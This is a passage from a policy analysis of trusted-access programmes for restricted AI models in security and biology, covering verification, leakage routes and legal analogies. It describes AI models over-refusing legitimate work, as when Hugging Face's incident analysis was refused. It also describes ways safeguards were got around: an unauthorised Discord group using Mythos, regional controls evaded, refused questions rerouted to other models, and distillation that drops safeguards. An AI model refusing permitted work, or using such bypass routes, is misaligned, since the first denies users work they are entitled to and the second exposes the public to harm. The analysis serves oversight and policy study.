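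Anthropic first shared its Mythos models with organisations it chose for Project Glasswing. Those organisations moved to Specialized Access without new approval for the current models, whereas later applicants have to pass a review.

The current version of the rules no longer includes the five factors, so rejected applicants have less guidance. Before October, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said the company expected to "occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly" and directed people to an appeal form. The current rules instead let rejected applicants apply again after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. That may be quicker for someone who forgot a document, but it is little help to an applicant whose evidence was good and whom the reviewer misjudged. Applicants also cannot correct a mistake after submitting the form, so they may have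 to wait until the next attempt to fix even a wrong address.

### Biology

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is open to organisations but not to individuals acting on their own. It covers the company's mainline models, while GPT-Rosalind, a more capable model for the life sciences, has a separate application. The applicant must prove its identity and describe a research purpose consistent with its mission. An approved organisation may use the models only for the activities in its application, which can include vaccine development, diagnostics and supervised teaching.

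The form puts much more weight on insider threats than the cyber programmes do. It asks organisations to confirm that they have ways to report misconduct, that they review who has access, and that a named person watches for insider threats. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund, and most customers must agree to cover third-party claims if someone misuses their access.

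These demands are reasonable for a pharmaceutical company, but a laboratory of three people can't easily separate sensitive duties among its staff or appoint someone to watch the other two. It may also hesitate to accept open-ended liability. Many university laboratories could presumably rely on their institution's policies, but a scientist would first have to find an official with authority to sign.

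On 27 August 2026, Anthropic announced that it had enrolled the first participants in its newer Life Sciences Verification Program, under arrangements it was developing with the US government. The programme gives professionals a Mythos model with safeguards meant for research and drug development, but keeps its other safeguards. Anthropic said on 1 September that only a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at first. By November researchers could apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The company's announcements don't specify the evidence it requires, its target for decisions or the number of participants.

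Anthropic was already checking scientists' credentials for the 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions that the August announcement offered to scientists around the world. Applicants had to lead research at an academic or nonprofit institution, and could then add other members of the laboratory. Biologists and chemists who passed this check still had to use Opus models, because the Fable models continued to block professional biology. The difference is reasonable, because confirming that someone runs a laboratory is enough for a discount but doesn't show what the laboratory works on or who else will use the account.

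For some tasks, an exemption from safeguards may help a biologist more than access to a stronger model. In Anthropic's test of designing proteins that bind to a chosen target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. A scientist who has to use Opus would therefore lose little on this kind of work if the safeguards were off, but could lose nearly all of the model's help when they intervene.

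### Who is left out

Independent security researchers have done better under the new rules than one might expect. In April, only about 40 organisations had access to Anthropic's strongest model. Now an individual with a paid account and a passport can apply for the latest Mythos model and hope for an answer in two days. The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) reports that its writer was approved that spring, when the programme still had a single level, and that "the path was open in 3 hours". This case shows that the process can be quick, but it is little evidence of other applicants' chances.

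Individuals can be admitted, but are limited in what they may do. A bug bounty hunter with Defense Access can confirm that a vulnerability is real, but writing exploits and penetration testing require the tier above, Red Team Access. This boundary is awkward because a working exploit is often the best proof that a flaw matters. A freelancer could set up a company and apply for Red Team Access, perhaps citing credit for finding a vulnerability as evidence. But the company would still have to meet the security requirements, and would need separate approval to work for clients.

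Anthropic accepts one application per organisation, and an owner or administrator of the account must submit it, so an employee's access can depend on someone else. If no owner or administrator of a hospital's account applies, the hospital's security analyst can't get access through that account. The analyst could apply as an individual, but the approval would not carry over to the hospital's account.

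Organisations outside the United States have had to wait longer. Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to American organisations after the June suspension and released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at first. This doesn't appear to be a settled policy. Before those releases, Anthropic had announced plans to extend Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, and in October it was working with the US government to admit more organisations in the US and abroad. Still, a foreign applicant for the top tier needs to satisfy another country's government. Foreign firms may also have trouble with the legal-environment factor, which they can't change by improving their own conduct.

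Others may qualify but reject the conditions. Some security researchers publish under pseudonyms, and someone investigating government spyware may have good reason not to give an American company a passport and a selfie. Anthropic also requires data retention, by default for 30 days with Mythos models. Organisations that already had an exemption from retention for its Fable or Mythos models can keep it, which mainly helps large customers. A lone researcher with a confidential source may need privacy at least as much as a bank does, but doesn't get an exemption.

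When AI models refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack in July, its staff needed an answer during the incident, so even a two-day decision on an access application would have been too slow. Companies can avoid this delay by applying in advance, but many won't think to do so until they have been blocked. Free users must buy a plan before they can apply to Anthropic's programme.

It is hard to say how many people these rules exclude. The figures of 40 and 150 count organisations that Anthropic selected, while OpenAI's "thousands" was a planned figure. None of them shows how many applied, how many were rejected or how many of the rejected were legitimate. Companies could easily publish the first two numbers. Their own records would not show how many people read the requirements and gave up, or never learned that the programme existed.

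A useful survey would randomly sample security workers or biologists rather than applicants. Respondents would report whether a model had blocked their work, whether they knew about trusted access, whether they had applied and what happened next. Eckert's survey of American nonprofits did something similar for bank transfers. Without such a survey, an approval rate of 95% could mean either that the rules are generous or that nearly everyone who expected to be rejected did not apply.

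### Checking the person or checking the request

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025), Evžen Wybitul proposed that providers give dual-use answers only to verified users. Verification would give the provider evidence about the user from outside the conversation, which a classifier lacks.

The value of verification depends on how many malicious and honest applicants it rejects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100,000 people apply and 100 of them are malicious. If the check admits 90% of honest applicants and 1% of malicious ones, it admits 89,910 honest users and one malicious user. The malicious share falls from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 90,000 users. If answering a harmful request does 10,000 times as much damage as refusing a legitimate one, the provider should refuse dual-use requests from the full applicant pool but can answer them from admitted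 users.

Suppose the provider demands more documents, and this halves both admission rates. The proportion of malicious users stays at about one in 90,000, but the programme turns away another 44,955 honest people to reduce the expected number of malicious users from 1 to 0.5. The stricter rule is worth having only if admitting one malicious user does more harm than wrongly excluding about 90,000 honest ones. That may be true for pandemic viruses, but it is much less plausible for routine malware analysis, which is an argument for the lighter checks that Anthropic uses at its lowest tier.

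Verification is useless if malicious applicants pass as easily as honest ones, and some of the scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed in 2026 had real credentials. Identity checks are probably best at stopping amateurs and impostors, who would also gain the most from a model's help. These checks are weaker against a government that can supply its scientists with everything the application requires.

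A check on identity also doesn't establish permission for a particular task. In OpenAI's example, the user gave GPT-5.5-Cyber the address of a live website but no evidence of permission to attack it. Anthropic asks red teams to confirm that someone authorises each test, but the applicant confirms this only once, before most of the tests exist. AI providers could better check permission for websites by making users prove that they control a domain before attacking it, for example by placing a code on the site. Companies that issue security certificates already require such proof from applicants. OpenAI has said that broader access will depend partly on greater confidence about which systems users target. An equivalent for biology is harder to think of, because nobody owns a pathogen's genome in the way that a company owns a server.

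Under Irregular's 2026 framework, *Navigating Dual-Use*, providers instead judge the content of a request. A pseudonymous researcher or a student in Lagos gets the same answer as an engineer at a large American company, without having to apply or wait. Providers can also refuse a dangerous request from someone with excellent credentials.

If a penetration tester and a criminal send the same request, a system that judges only content has to answer both or refuse both. People can also get past it by splitting a harmful task into harmless steps or by avoiding alarming words.

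Identity-based access does not solve this problem, because a provider still has to decide which requests require verification. If Anthropic had applied such a rule to Fable 5 with its launch filter, a pupil would have had to prove their identity to ask about natural selection in giraffes. Verification can even make a wide filter easier to defend, because the provider can tell users who complain to apply for access. OpenAI does roughly this when it blocks a cyber request, inviting the user to rephrase it or join the trusted-access programme.

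Existing programmes check both what is being asked and who is asking. Anthropic blocks some kinds of content depending on who the user is, and others for everybody. Combining the checks seems better than using either alone, provided that the content check is precise enough that most people never need to identify themselves. A student should be able to ask what a virus is without proving who they are. Someone designing changes to a dangerous virus probably should have to identify themselves, though small laboratories need a realistic way to do it.

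### Charges of gatekeeping

The companies' access rules also affect competition. In April, Fouad Matin, a security researcher at OpenAI, told reporters that no one should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. He was defending OpenAI's plan for a broad programme, which the company contrasted with Anthropic's small group of partners. But OpenAI gave the more permissive model first to vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. Two weeks later, TechCrunch ran a story headlined "After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too", which AppSec Santa lists among its sources.

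OpenAI replied that access would expand as it verified more people. That is a fair answer to the complaint about pace, but it doesn't fully answer the one about picking winners, because OpenAI also considers how much an applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem. An established company whose products protect millions of customers will do well on that criterion. Admitting it first may well protect the most people, but it also gives the company an advantage over a start-up with a better product.

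Companies now advertise their approval. In an announcement cited by AppSec Santa, IRONSCALES presented itself as the first email security vendor verified under Anthropic's programme. Customers could easily mistake this for an endorsement, when Anthropic had only agreed to relax some restrictions.

Anthropic has a more direct conflict of interest, because it sells its own security product. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches, was running on Mythos 5.1 by the beginning of September. In early October, other companies that wanted to offer customers a product built on their Cyber Verification access could only register their interest. Anthropic has since opened applications for some defensive products, so the head start may have been short. It also had a plausible safety reason, since Anthropic can monitor its own product more closely than someone else's.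 Claude Security also lets customers who haven't been verified get some benefit from the stronger model.

Anthropic says it wants to get these capabilities to defenders "as widely as we responsibly can", and the expansion from about 40 organisations in April to individual applicants in the autumn supports that. But Anthropic decides what "responsibly" means, reviews the applications and can withdraw access at its sole discretion. A rejected competitor cannot ask an independent body whether it was turned down for safety or business reasons. An outside reviewer could check this from a sample of rejected applications without publishing anyone's security details, and could also estimate how many rejections were mistakes.

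## How does restricted capability reach people it was kept from?

Restricted AI capability can leak in four ways. A vetted user can misuse their access. Someone can steal access or share it with people the company never approved. Users can hide who they are or which country they are in. If one model refuses to help, people can get help from a less restricted one. Public evidence is most extensive for users who hid their location, and there is almost none on misuse by vetted users.

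### Vetted users

No company seems to have publicly confirmed that a member of its trusted-access programme misused their access. The larger programmes are new, and companies have little reason to publicise such cases, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that vetting works.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes several attackers who used Claude to steal data and extort companies. Anthropic suspects they belonged to ShinyHunters, a criminal group known for such thefts. One of them claimed to have also collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two of the victims. Anthropic accepts public credit for finding a vulnerability as one sign that a testing firm is genuine, but a record of finding flaws is better evidence of skill than of honesty. A bounty alone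 would not have qualified this attacker, because Anthropic has other requirements too.

### Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it to about 40 organisations for defensive security work. A handful of people in a private Discord group had access to it the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later. According to The Next Web, the group had given Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

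The group collects information about unreleased AI models, and one member was a contractor for Anthropic. The users apparently did nothing harmful. The Decoder reported that they built simple websites, and Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026) quotes one who was interested in "playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them". This account comes from the group, and nobody seems to have published usage records that would confirm it. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models. The group reportedly still had access to Mythos when the story came out.

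Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, and that it had no evidence its own systems had been affected. It does not appear to have published the outcome, so outsiders can't tell when the company first noticed, or whether it would have noticed without a journalist's call.

David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that a leak "was bound to happen" and that thousands of people across the approved organisations probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have the model, but this was a guess. His point about numbers is sounder, because each employee and contractor with access was another person who could share it. According to a headline in Tech Brew (2026), the Discord group had Mythos before CISA, the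 US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, so for a time the restriction kept the model from a defender of public networks but not from some hobbyists.

### The suspected access to Mythos 5

On 13 June, the day after the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Semafor cited one unnamed person who said that the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). It was unclear which group this was, how it had got in, or how the White House had found out.

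Anthropic said officials had not mentioned Chinese access when they discussed the export controls with the company. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, publicly attributed the order to the jailbreak Amazon had reported.

Other outlets were more specific than Semafor. Albergotti wrote of "Mythos", a model launched in April, whereas the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) named Mythos 5. Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reported that the government suspected the group of using Amazon's jailbreak, a link absent from Albergotti's article.

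In September Anthropic said it had found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models. This counts a little against the suspicion of Chinese access, but a company can only report what it detects. The suspicion may be part of why everyone lost access to both models. When the government lifted the controls 18 days later, it was still unclear what Anthropic had done to keep foreign nationals out, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). That would be odd if Chinese access had been the main worry, although the company may have had reasons to keep a fix secret. A tally of leaks should exclude this case until someone publishes evidence for it.

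### Five biology cases

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Its September report describes five cases in which biologists used Claude despite these regional controls or disguised the purpose of their work. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries.

| Research | Who, when and how much | What the biology classifier did | What Claude contributed |
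|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to the chikungunya virus that affect how it spreads and evades immunity | A grant application sent through a platform with dozens of life scientists as users, May 2026 | Blocked the application | Editing of later research documents |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | One researcher, thousands of messages over several weeks, discovered in May 2026 | Confined the work to weak models | Mostly clerical help with data and planning |
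| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | One of more than a dozen customers of a reseller, about an hour of use | Did not block it | A complete draft of a grant application |
| Venom toxins, for painkillers and other drugs | One researcher in a state-supported programme, banned in May 2026 | Let most of it through | A catalogue of toxins and a system for designing new ones |
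| Redesign of various toxins | One researcher in a national programme, banned in May 2026 | Let most of it through | Computational design and quarterly progress reports |

Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases, but the operator of the chikungunya platform was back within days, and the research continued. None of these projects is known to have produced a weapon. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm or that the cases are evidence of an imminent threat.

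Anthropic also examined 30 days of activity associated with institutions in adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as potentially concerning. Anthropic described them more mildly, calling most of them "ordinary civilian science" and saying that some had notable dual-use potential, without giving a number.

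### Leakage stopped, or science blocked?

In the chikungunya case, Anthropic may have blocked legitimate research and then banned the people doing it, or it may have stopped a leak. The virus causes pain that can last for months, and no licensed drug treats it. The planned experiments could help scientists develop a vaccine or a treatment, but they could also make the virus more dangerous. The grant application would look much the same whether the scientists wanted a vaccine or someone at the military institute where the work was to take place wanted a weapon.

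Even scientists who answer honestly might be wrong about what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive work.

The warning signs in these cases also differ in strength. Anyone using Claude from a blocked country has to conceal their location, even if they are working on a vaccine, so concealment is weak evidence of what they intend. The military connection is somewhat stronger evidence, but armies also fund research to protect their soldiers from disease. The researcher in the fifth case told Claude to keep the descriptions of the toxins vague in progress reports, which is more suspicious, though some research programmes have commercial secrets to protect.

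Anthropic may still have been right to block this work, given how much harm a pandemic would do. But most of these cases are unresolved, so a company that counts every such refusal as a weapon prevented will exaggerate the benefits of its safeguards, and a critic who counts every one as a wronged scientist will exaggerate the harm.

Anthropic banned the accounts in the two toxin cases for using Claude from unsupported regions, which broke its rules whatever the toxins were for. By that standard, using Claude for ordinary civilian science in those regions is leakage too. But when the chikungunya platform's developer had Claude write code to send refused biology questions to other companies' models, the instructions described the job as over-refusal mitigation.

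Anthropic concluded from the toxin cases that it can safely offer its most advanced biological capabilities only through programmes for trusted users. Such programmes would help scientists whose country and employer Anthropic accepts, but an honest scientist in a blocked country would go from having some requests refused to having no lawful access to those capabilities.

### Stolen keys and copied models

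The suspected ShinyHunters attackers also stole some of their victims' API keys for AI models. They used one key for about three weeks to break into a French retail chain, probe an online identity service and continue an attack on a nonprofit. Cancelling a stolen key ends the thief's access but does not recover the data already taken.

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, leaks capability on a much larger scale. Anthropic accused seven Chinese AI companies of covertly distilling Claude. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba and 23 million to Moonshot between May and July 2026, and 12.1 million to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. Moonshot declined to comment to CNN. Anthropic had seen no such attempts against Mythos Preview or Mythos 5.

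Most of these exchanges concerned coding, reasoning and other ordinary skills. But Anthropic found in its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even if the copied conversations contain little about either. The original model's safeguards do not carry over. A company with hidden access can therefore use distillation to make a substitute that many other people can use.

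Some people reached Claude this way without knowing it. Anthropic reports that over ten days, Moonshot passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its Kimi model. This might explain Kimi's contradictory results on the two biology benchmarks, but nobody seems to have checked.

### Less restricted models

A refusal can also send people to another model. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, tried to copy Fable's hacking skills but gave up because the cyber safeguards spoiled the results. According to Anthropic, its staff then switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. Zhipu still got some of what it wanted this way.

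The researcher working on bird flu had to settle for Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of Anthropic's weaker models. Anthropic estimates that they gave limited help, much less than a stronger model would have. The classifier succeeded if the researcher had nothing better to turn to. But in the chikungunya case, the platform passed its users' refused questions to a competitor. Anthropic would record a block even if the user got a full answer seconds later.

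Honest users do the same, as Hugging Face did when it turned to GLM-5.2 in July. GLM is Zhipu's family of models, and Anthropic says Zhipu was using Claude's reasoning to train GLM in June, though perhaps too late to affect GLM-5.2. The U.S. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), sent in August, cites the Hugging Face episode as a reason why customers may drop American models. The senators were worried about losing business to China, but the episode also matters for security, because a model that will analyse malicious code for any defender who downloads it will probably do so for attackers too.

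### Counting uplift instead of accounts

The number of unauthorised accounts is a poor measure of leakage because it leaves out what their users could have done anyway. A better measure is added uplift. Let R be a person's chance of completing a harmful task with the restricted model, and A the chance with the best help available elsewhere. The added uplift is R − A. If p is the chance that the person is malicious and H is the harm that success would cause, the expected harm from the leak is

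p × (R − A) × H,

added up over everyone who got in.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 criminals use stolen accounts for a task that a free model does almost as well. Their chance of success rises from 30% to 30.1%, so the leak leads to one extra crime. Now suppose five people get a model that can do something no free model can, and their chance of success rises from zero to 40%. That leads to two extra crimes, probably worse ones, from only five accounts.

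By this measure, the Mythos Preview incident did almost no harm, since any model can build a simple website. Criminals with the same access could have done a lot of harm. It makes sense to record both the harm a leak caused and the harm it could have caused, because the actual harm depends on who happened to get in.

The hardest part is estimating A. Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) describes a June letter in which more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives told the government that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". If they were right, a leak of Mythos would add little. But an administration official told Axios that no other model on the market posed the same risk. Senator Mark Warner said that the tool had broken into almost all of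 the government's classified systems within hours, which is alarming but doesn't show whether a cheaper model would have failed. The experts wanted the models back, and the official was defending the order that had removed them. Neither side seems to have published a test of Mythos against freely available models on the same tasks.

Anthropic's estimates of uplift use a different baseline. The hacking section of its September report defines uplift as "how much more harm was caused with AI versus without AI". This definition is useful for judging what AI in general has done for criminals, but it overstates what a leak from one company adds, because an attacker who loses Claude can usually go to another model. For bird flu, Anthropic compared its weak models with its stronger ones, which again leaves out what the researcher could have got elsewhere.

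A also rises over time. If a free model will match a restricted one in six months, a leak today gives an attacker at most a six-month head start. That may be enough to do a lot of damage with unfixed software flaws. The head start matters less for a biology project that takes years, since its scientists could wait for the free model.

### What companies do not publish

Anthropic's report contains more detail about misuse than most companies have released. As far as Anthropic knew, no private company had previously published evidence that its platform might have been used for biological weapons development. But Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and new, and it warns that they aren't typical, so they don't show how often safeguards fail or whether they fail more often than a year ago. A company that publishes nothing may have just as many safeguard failures and will look safer.

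Companies generally don't report how many unauthorised users they find by each route, how long those users had access, or whether the company or an outsider noticed first. They also don't report how many vetted users they have removed for misuse, or how many banned users turned out to be legitimate. Anthropic could publish the number of dual-use projects among the 35 and the outcome of its Mythos Preview investigation without helping an attacker.

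Some of this information may not exist. In the chikungunya case, part of the traffic was exempt from data retention, so Anthropic could not see its content.

The most important missing figure is A. When a company finds that someone used a restricted model for a dangerous task, it could give the same task to the best freely available models, have experts compare the results, and publish the difference without describing the task. A small difference would suggest that the restriction was mostly inconveniencing honest users, while a large one would be a good argument for keeping it.

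## Which lessons from the aid exemptions carry over to AI?

The aid record is useful for predicting the way cautious intermediaries behave once a rule permits something, but it is a poor guide to how much leakage an AI company can accept. Two other American cases are closer to AI in some respects: the security rules for research on dangerous pathogens and the legal protection for people who break into computer systems to fix them.

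### Where the analogy holds

Banks and AI companies both have to guard against rare but serious harm without knowing what a customer intends, and when they wrongly refuse, other people bear most of the loss. Banks in this position often refuse payments that the law permits, and AI companies will probably behave similarly.

The closest parallel is that honest people's proof of permission seems to have counted against them. *Landmark UN Humanitarian Sanctions Exemption Is a Massive Win* (Crystal, 2023) reports that banks sometimes treated an aid group's official licence as a warning sign, because it suggested that the group was working at the edge of the law. In the American student cyber-defence competition, AI models also refused more often when students said they had permission, though possibly for different reasons. An exemption works better if the intermediary can confirm it independently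 and the user never has to bring it up.

### Where it breaks down

Aid groups are few, and most have records of registrations, grants and coordination meetings, so Resolution 2664 could exempt organisations by their links to the UN. More than a billion people use AI, and a provider may know little about most of them beyond an email address. An exemption for named institutions would miss nearly everyone a filter wrongly blocks. It could still cover much of the riskiest work, because few people have a good reason to modify a dangerous virus. At the end of 2024, only 8,902 people had US clearance to handle the pathogens and toxins on the government's restricted list, according to the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces the rules.

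Partial enforcement also works less well for knowledge than for money, because knowledge can be copied. A bank that stops nine of ten diverted payments of equal size prevents nine-tenths of the loss. But if an AI company stops nine of ten people who want the same weapon design and the tenth posts it online, the company may prevent almost nothing. This is a reason to have very strict controls on the few answers that would be dangerous if copied, and to doubt filters that some people can get past, since these can burden honest users as much as reliable filters do while preventing little of the harm.

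Aid has a stronger legal basis than access to AI. International humanitarian law protects relief work in wartime, and Crystal writes that UN sanctions never prohibit humanitarian activity in principle. Campaigners could therefore ask the Security Council to align its sanctions with existing law. A biologist has no comparable legal claim to use Claude, because access to a commercial model depends on a contract, and the company writes most of the terms.

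AI companies can correct mistakes much faster than governments. Aid groups campaigned for more than ten years before the Council passed Resolution 2664, whereas Anthropic reversed its hidden limits on AI research within a day and narrowed its biology filter within two months. But a rule that can change in weeks makes it hard to plan a water project in Yemen or a drug-discovery programme built on one company's model. In January 2024 the United States announced sanctions on the Houthis, the armed group that controls much of Yemen, thirty days before they took effect. According to Debarre, the delay gave officials time to put exemptions in place and to talk to the organisations that aid depends on. A provider could give similar notice before tightening a filter, unless it must close a dangerous gap immediately.

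### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

*Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) traces the American pathogen rules to a 1995 case. Larry Wayne Harris, who had microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a culture collection. He used fake letterhead and gave his home address as the laboratory's. The collection approved his account, and its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about the wait and described his planned experiments.

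From 1997, laboratories had to register before shipping or receiving the listed "select agents". In 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to targets in the United States, killing five people. Congress then extended the rules to anyone who possessed a select agent, and added a requirement for background checks.

Dias and colleagues studied the effects in a 2010 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They counted research papers on anthrax and Ebola before and after 2002, excluding those the rules would not affect, such as review articles, and compared the totals with government research funding. As a control, they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and is not a select agent. The figures in the first two columns below are from Morse, and the other columns are calculated from them.

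| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper multiplied by | Compared with the control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

Research became more expensive for the control too, so the often-quoted two- to fivefold increase overstates what the rules could have caused. Even the smaller increases in the last column may have other causes. The study did not account for the type of research, and animal experiments in high-security laboratories cost far more than work in a test tube. Funding also surged after 2001, and a field that suddenly receives a lot of money may spend it less efficiently. Anthrax and Ebola came under the same rules, yet the cost per paper rose much more for anthrax. Ebola laboratories may already have had most of the required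 security, but something other than the rules could also have driven up the cost of anthrax research.

The total number of papers rose after 2002, and more scientists and institutions joined the field. But newcomers were more likely to leave than newcomers to *Klebsiella* research. Collaboration with foreign scientists fell in the part of anthrax research that did not require possession of live, virulent bacteria. The possession rules should have affected that work least, so the fall looks like a chilling effect, though the study can't prove it.

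Interviews help explain where the money and time went. Grant, in *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, reports that some scientists told Elizabeth Casman, who led the study, that research money was paying for guards and cameras. They also had to record precise volumes even when moving samples between containers within a laboratory. Lisa Hensley, an Army virologist, needed about a month to get into a top-security laboratory in 1998. By 2010, with background checks and psychological and medical tests, new staff needed six to nine months just to enter a laboratory one level below and start training for the top level. Wilkie, in *Today's World*, describes an anthrax researcher with $3 million in defence funding who waited nearly three years for the strain she needed.

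Yet in a survey that Morse cites, 93.4% of investigators thought the government should regulate these agents, and they considered the background check the most effective part of the rules. Morse co-chaired the committee that designed the first version, but the survey respondents were the people who had to follow the rules. The result suggests that scientists will accept a restriction if they think it targets the right danger, which is somewhat encouraging for AI companies that keep their filters narrow.

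### Protection for good-faith hacking

Security researchers in the United States had to worry about both the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids bypassing digital locks on copyrighted works, including software, and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids unauthorised access to computers. A 2015 exemption from the DMCA, reprinted in Rapid7's *New DMCA Exemption is a Positive Step for Security Researchers* (2015), covers anyone who does good-faith security research on a lawfully acquired device, but only if the research breaks no other law, including the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. As with aid to Somalia, people exempt from one law could still be liable under another.

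In May 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for good-faith security research. The policy's definition of such research, which Legal News quotes in full, requires researchers to avoid harming anyone and to use what they learn mainly to improve security. Prosecutors must also consult a specialist unit before charging anyone under the Act (iTnews, *'White hat' hackers no longer risk prosecution by the US*). But Krebs On Security (2022) warned in *What Counts as “Good Faith Security Research?”* that researchers can't use the policy as a defence in court and that companies can still sue them.

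In October 2024, the Copyright Office refused AI researchers' request for a DMCA exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems. NTIA, a US agency that advises on telecommunications policy, had supported the request. An official told IPWatchdog that the refusal was not a comment on the research itself, according to *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the explanation that the researchers' problems came from "third-party control of online platforms", not copyright law. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* points out that good-faith AI research still lacks a clear legal safe harbour if its purpose isn't security.

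The Copyright Office's explanation also applies to over-refusal. Someone who buys a router can take it apart without asking the manufacturer. Claude runs on computers that Anthropic controls, so even a perfect legal exemption would not make it answer a question or stop the company from closing an account. The AI equivalent of a lawfully acquired device is a model whose weights anyone can download. Hugging Face used such a model when commercial models refused to help with its security incident.

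### Whom to exempt, and how they qualify

The security-research exemptions depend on what someone does, so a hobbyist can qualify as easily as a large company. This works because prosecutors and judges look at what happened afterwards, including where the findings went and whether anyone was harmed. A safety classifier has to assess a request before the model answers, usually from a few lines of text. An AI company could partly copy the legal approach by answering more requests and reviewing suspicious accounts later. That makes sense for malware analysis or scans of a user's own website, where the company can limit the damage from a mistake, but not for answers whose harm couldn't be undone.

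For the most dangerous work, the pathogen rules require checks on the person, the institution and the project. A document alone is not enough, as Harris's fake letterhead shows. Even genuine credentials don't rule out misuse, since the anthrax in the 2001 letters presumably came from a federal laboratory. An AI exemption would therefore also need checks on users' conduct after approval, like those an employer would make on someone who handles anthrax.

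Combining these checks also creates a lot of work. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 changes to existing registrations, of which 551 altered a laboratory's stated work or its supporting documents. Research plans change often, so an AI company that approves specific projects would need either many reviewers or broader categories of approved work.

Standing permission is faster than permission on application, and the aid record strongly supports using it where mistakes are tolerable. Applications can take years. In the pathogen programme, fifteen new laboratories had applications under review in 2024, including two whose applications had been under review since 2019. The programme approved seven that year, and applicants withdrew two.

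The same programme can turn one decision into a general rule. A scientist can ask it to exclude a weakened strain from the restrictions, and if it agrees, it posts the decision so that others can use the strain too. AI companies could do this with the exemptions they grant case by case. If Anthropic decided that a kind of rare-disease research was safe enough for one laboratory, it could publish the category and retrain its classifier to permit the work for everyone. Some exemptions depend on who the applicant is and couldn't be extended this way, but exemptions for many biology questions probably could.

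### Assurances, reasons and appeals

A written assurance protects people only as far as its issuer has the power to keep it. In 2011 the State Department's promise about food aid in Somalia did not bind the Department of Justice, and the 2022 hacking policy does not bind private companies. Guidance can also be missing where it is most needed. By late 2024, six UN sanctions committees had published notices explaining how to apply Resolution 2664, but Debarre lists the Yemen sanctions and the ISIL and al-Qaida sanctions among those without a notice.

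An AI version would need assurances at two levels. The government could promise not to suspend a model over a minor bypass if the company had met an agreed testing standard and reported the problem promptly. After June 2026, such a promise might persuade Anthropic to accept a somewhat narrower safety margin. The company could then promise approved users that a blocked request within their permitted work would not count against their account. A company with less to fear may take less care, so the government's promise should depend on outside tests of what the filters miss.

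Reviewers can explain refusals and hear appeals more easily when they screen people than when they screen prompts. The Federal Select Agent Program refused clearance to 18 people in 2024 and published the number refused on each legal ground. Seven were in the country unlawfully, and six had serious criminal convictions. Four appealed and none succeeded. This could mean the checks are accurate, but the grounds are also easy to confirm. For example, the law bars anyone who has ever been committed to a mental institution, and a person can appeal because the record is wrong but not because the rule is unfair.

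AI companies often rely on vaguer judgements, such as whether an applicant's business is really defensive, so a second opinion would be more valuable, ideally from someone outside the company. Telling an applicant that the company could not confirm their employer reveals little, but explaining exactly which phrase triggered a filter could help an attacker. A company could not hear an appeal for every blocked prompt, but it could have experts review a random sample each month and use the mistakes to retrain the classifier.

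### Published errors and periodic review

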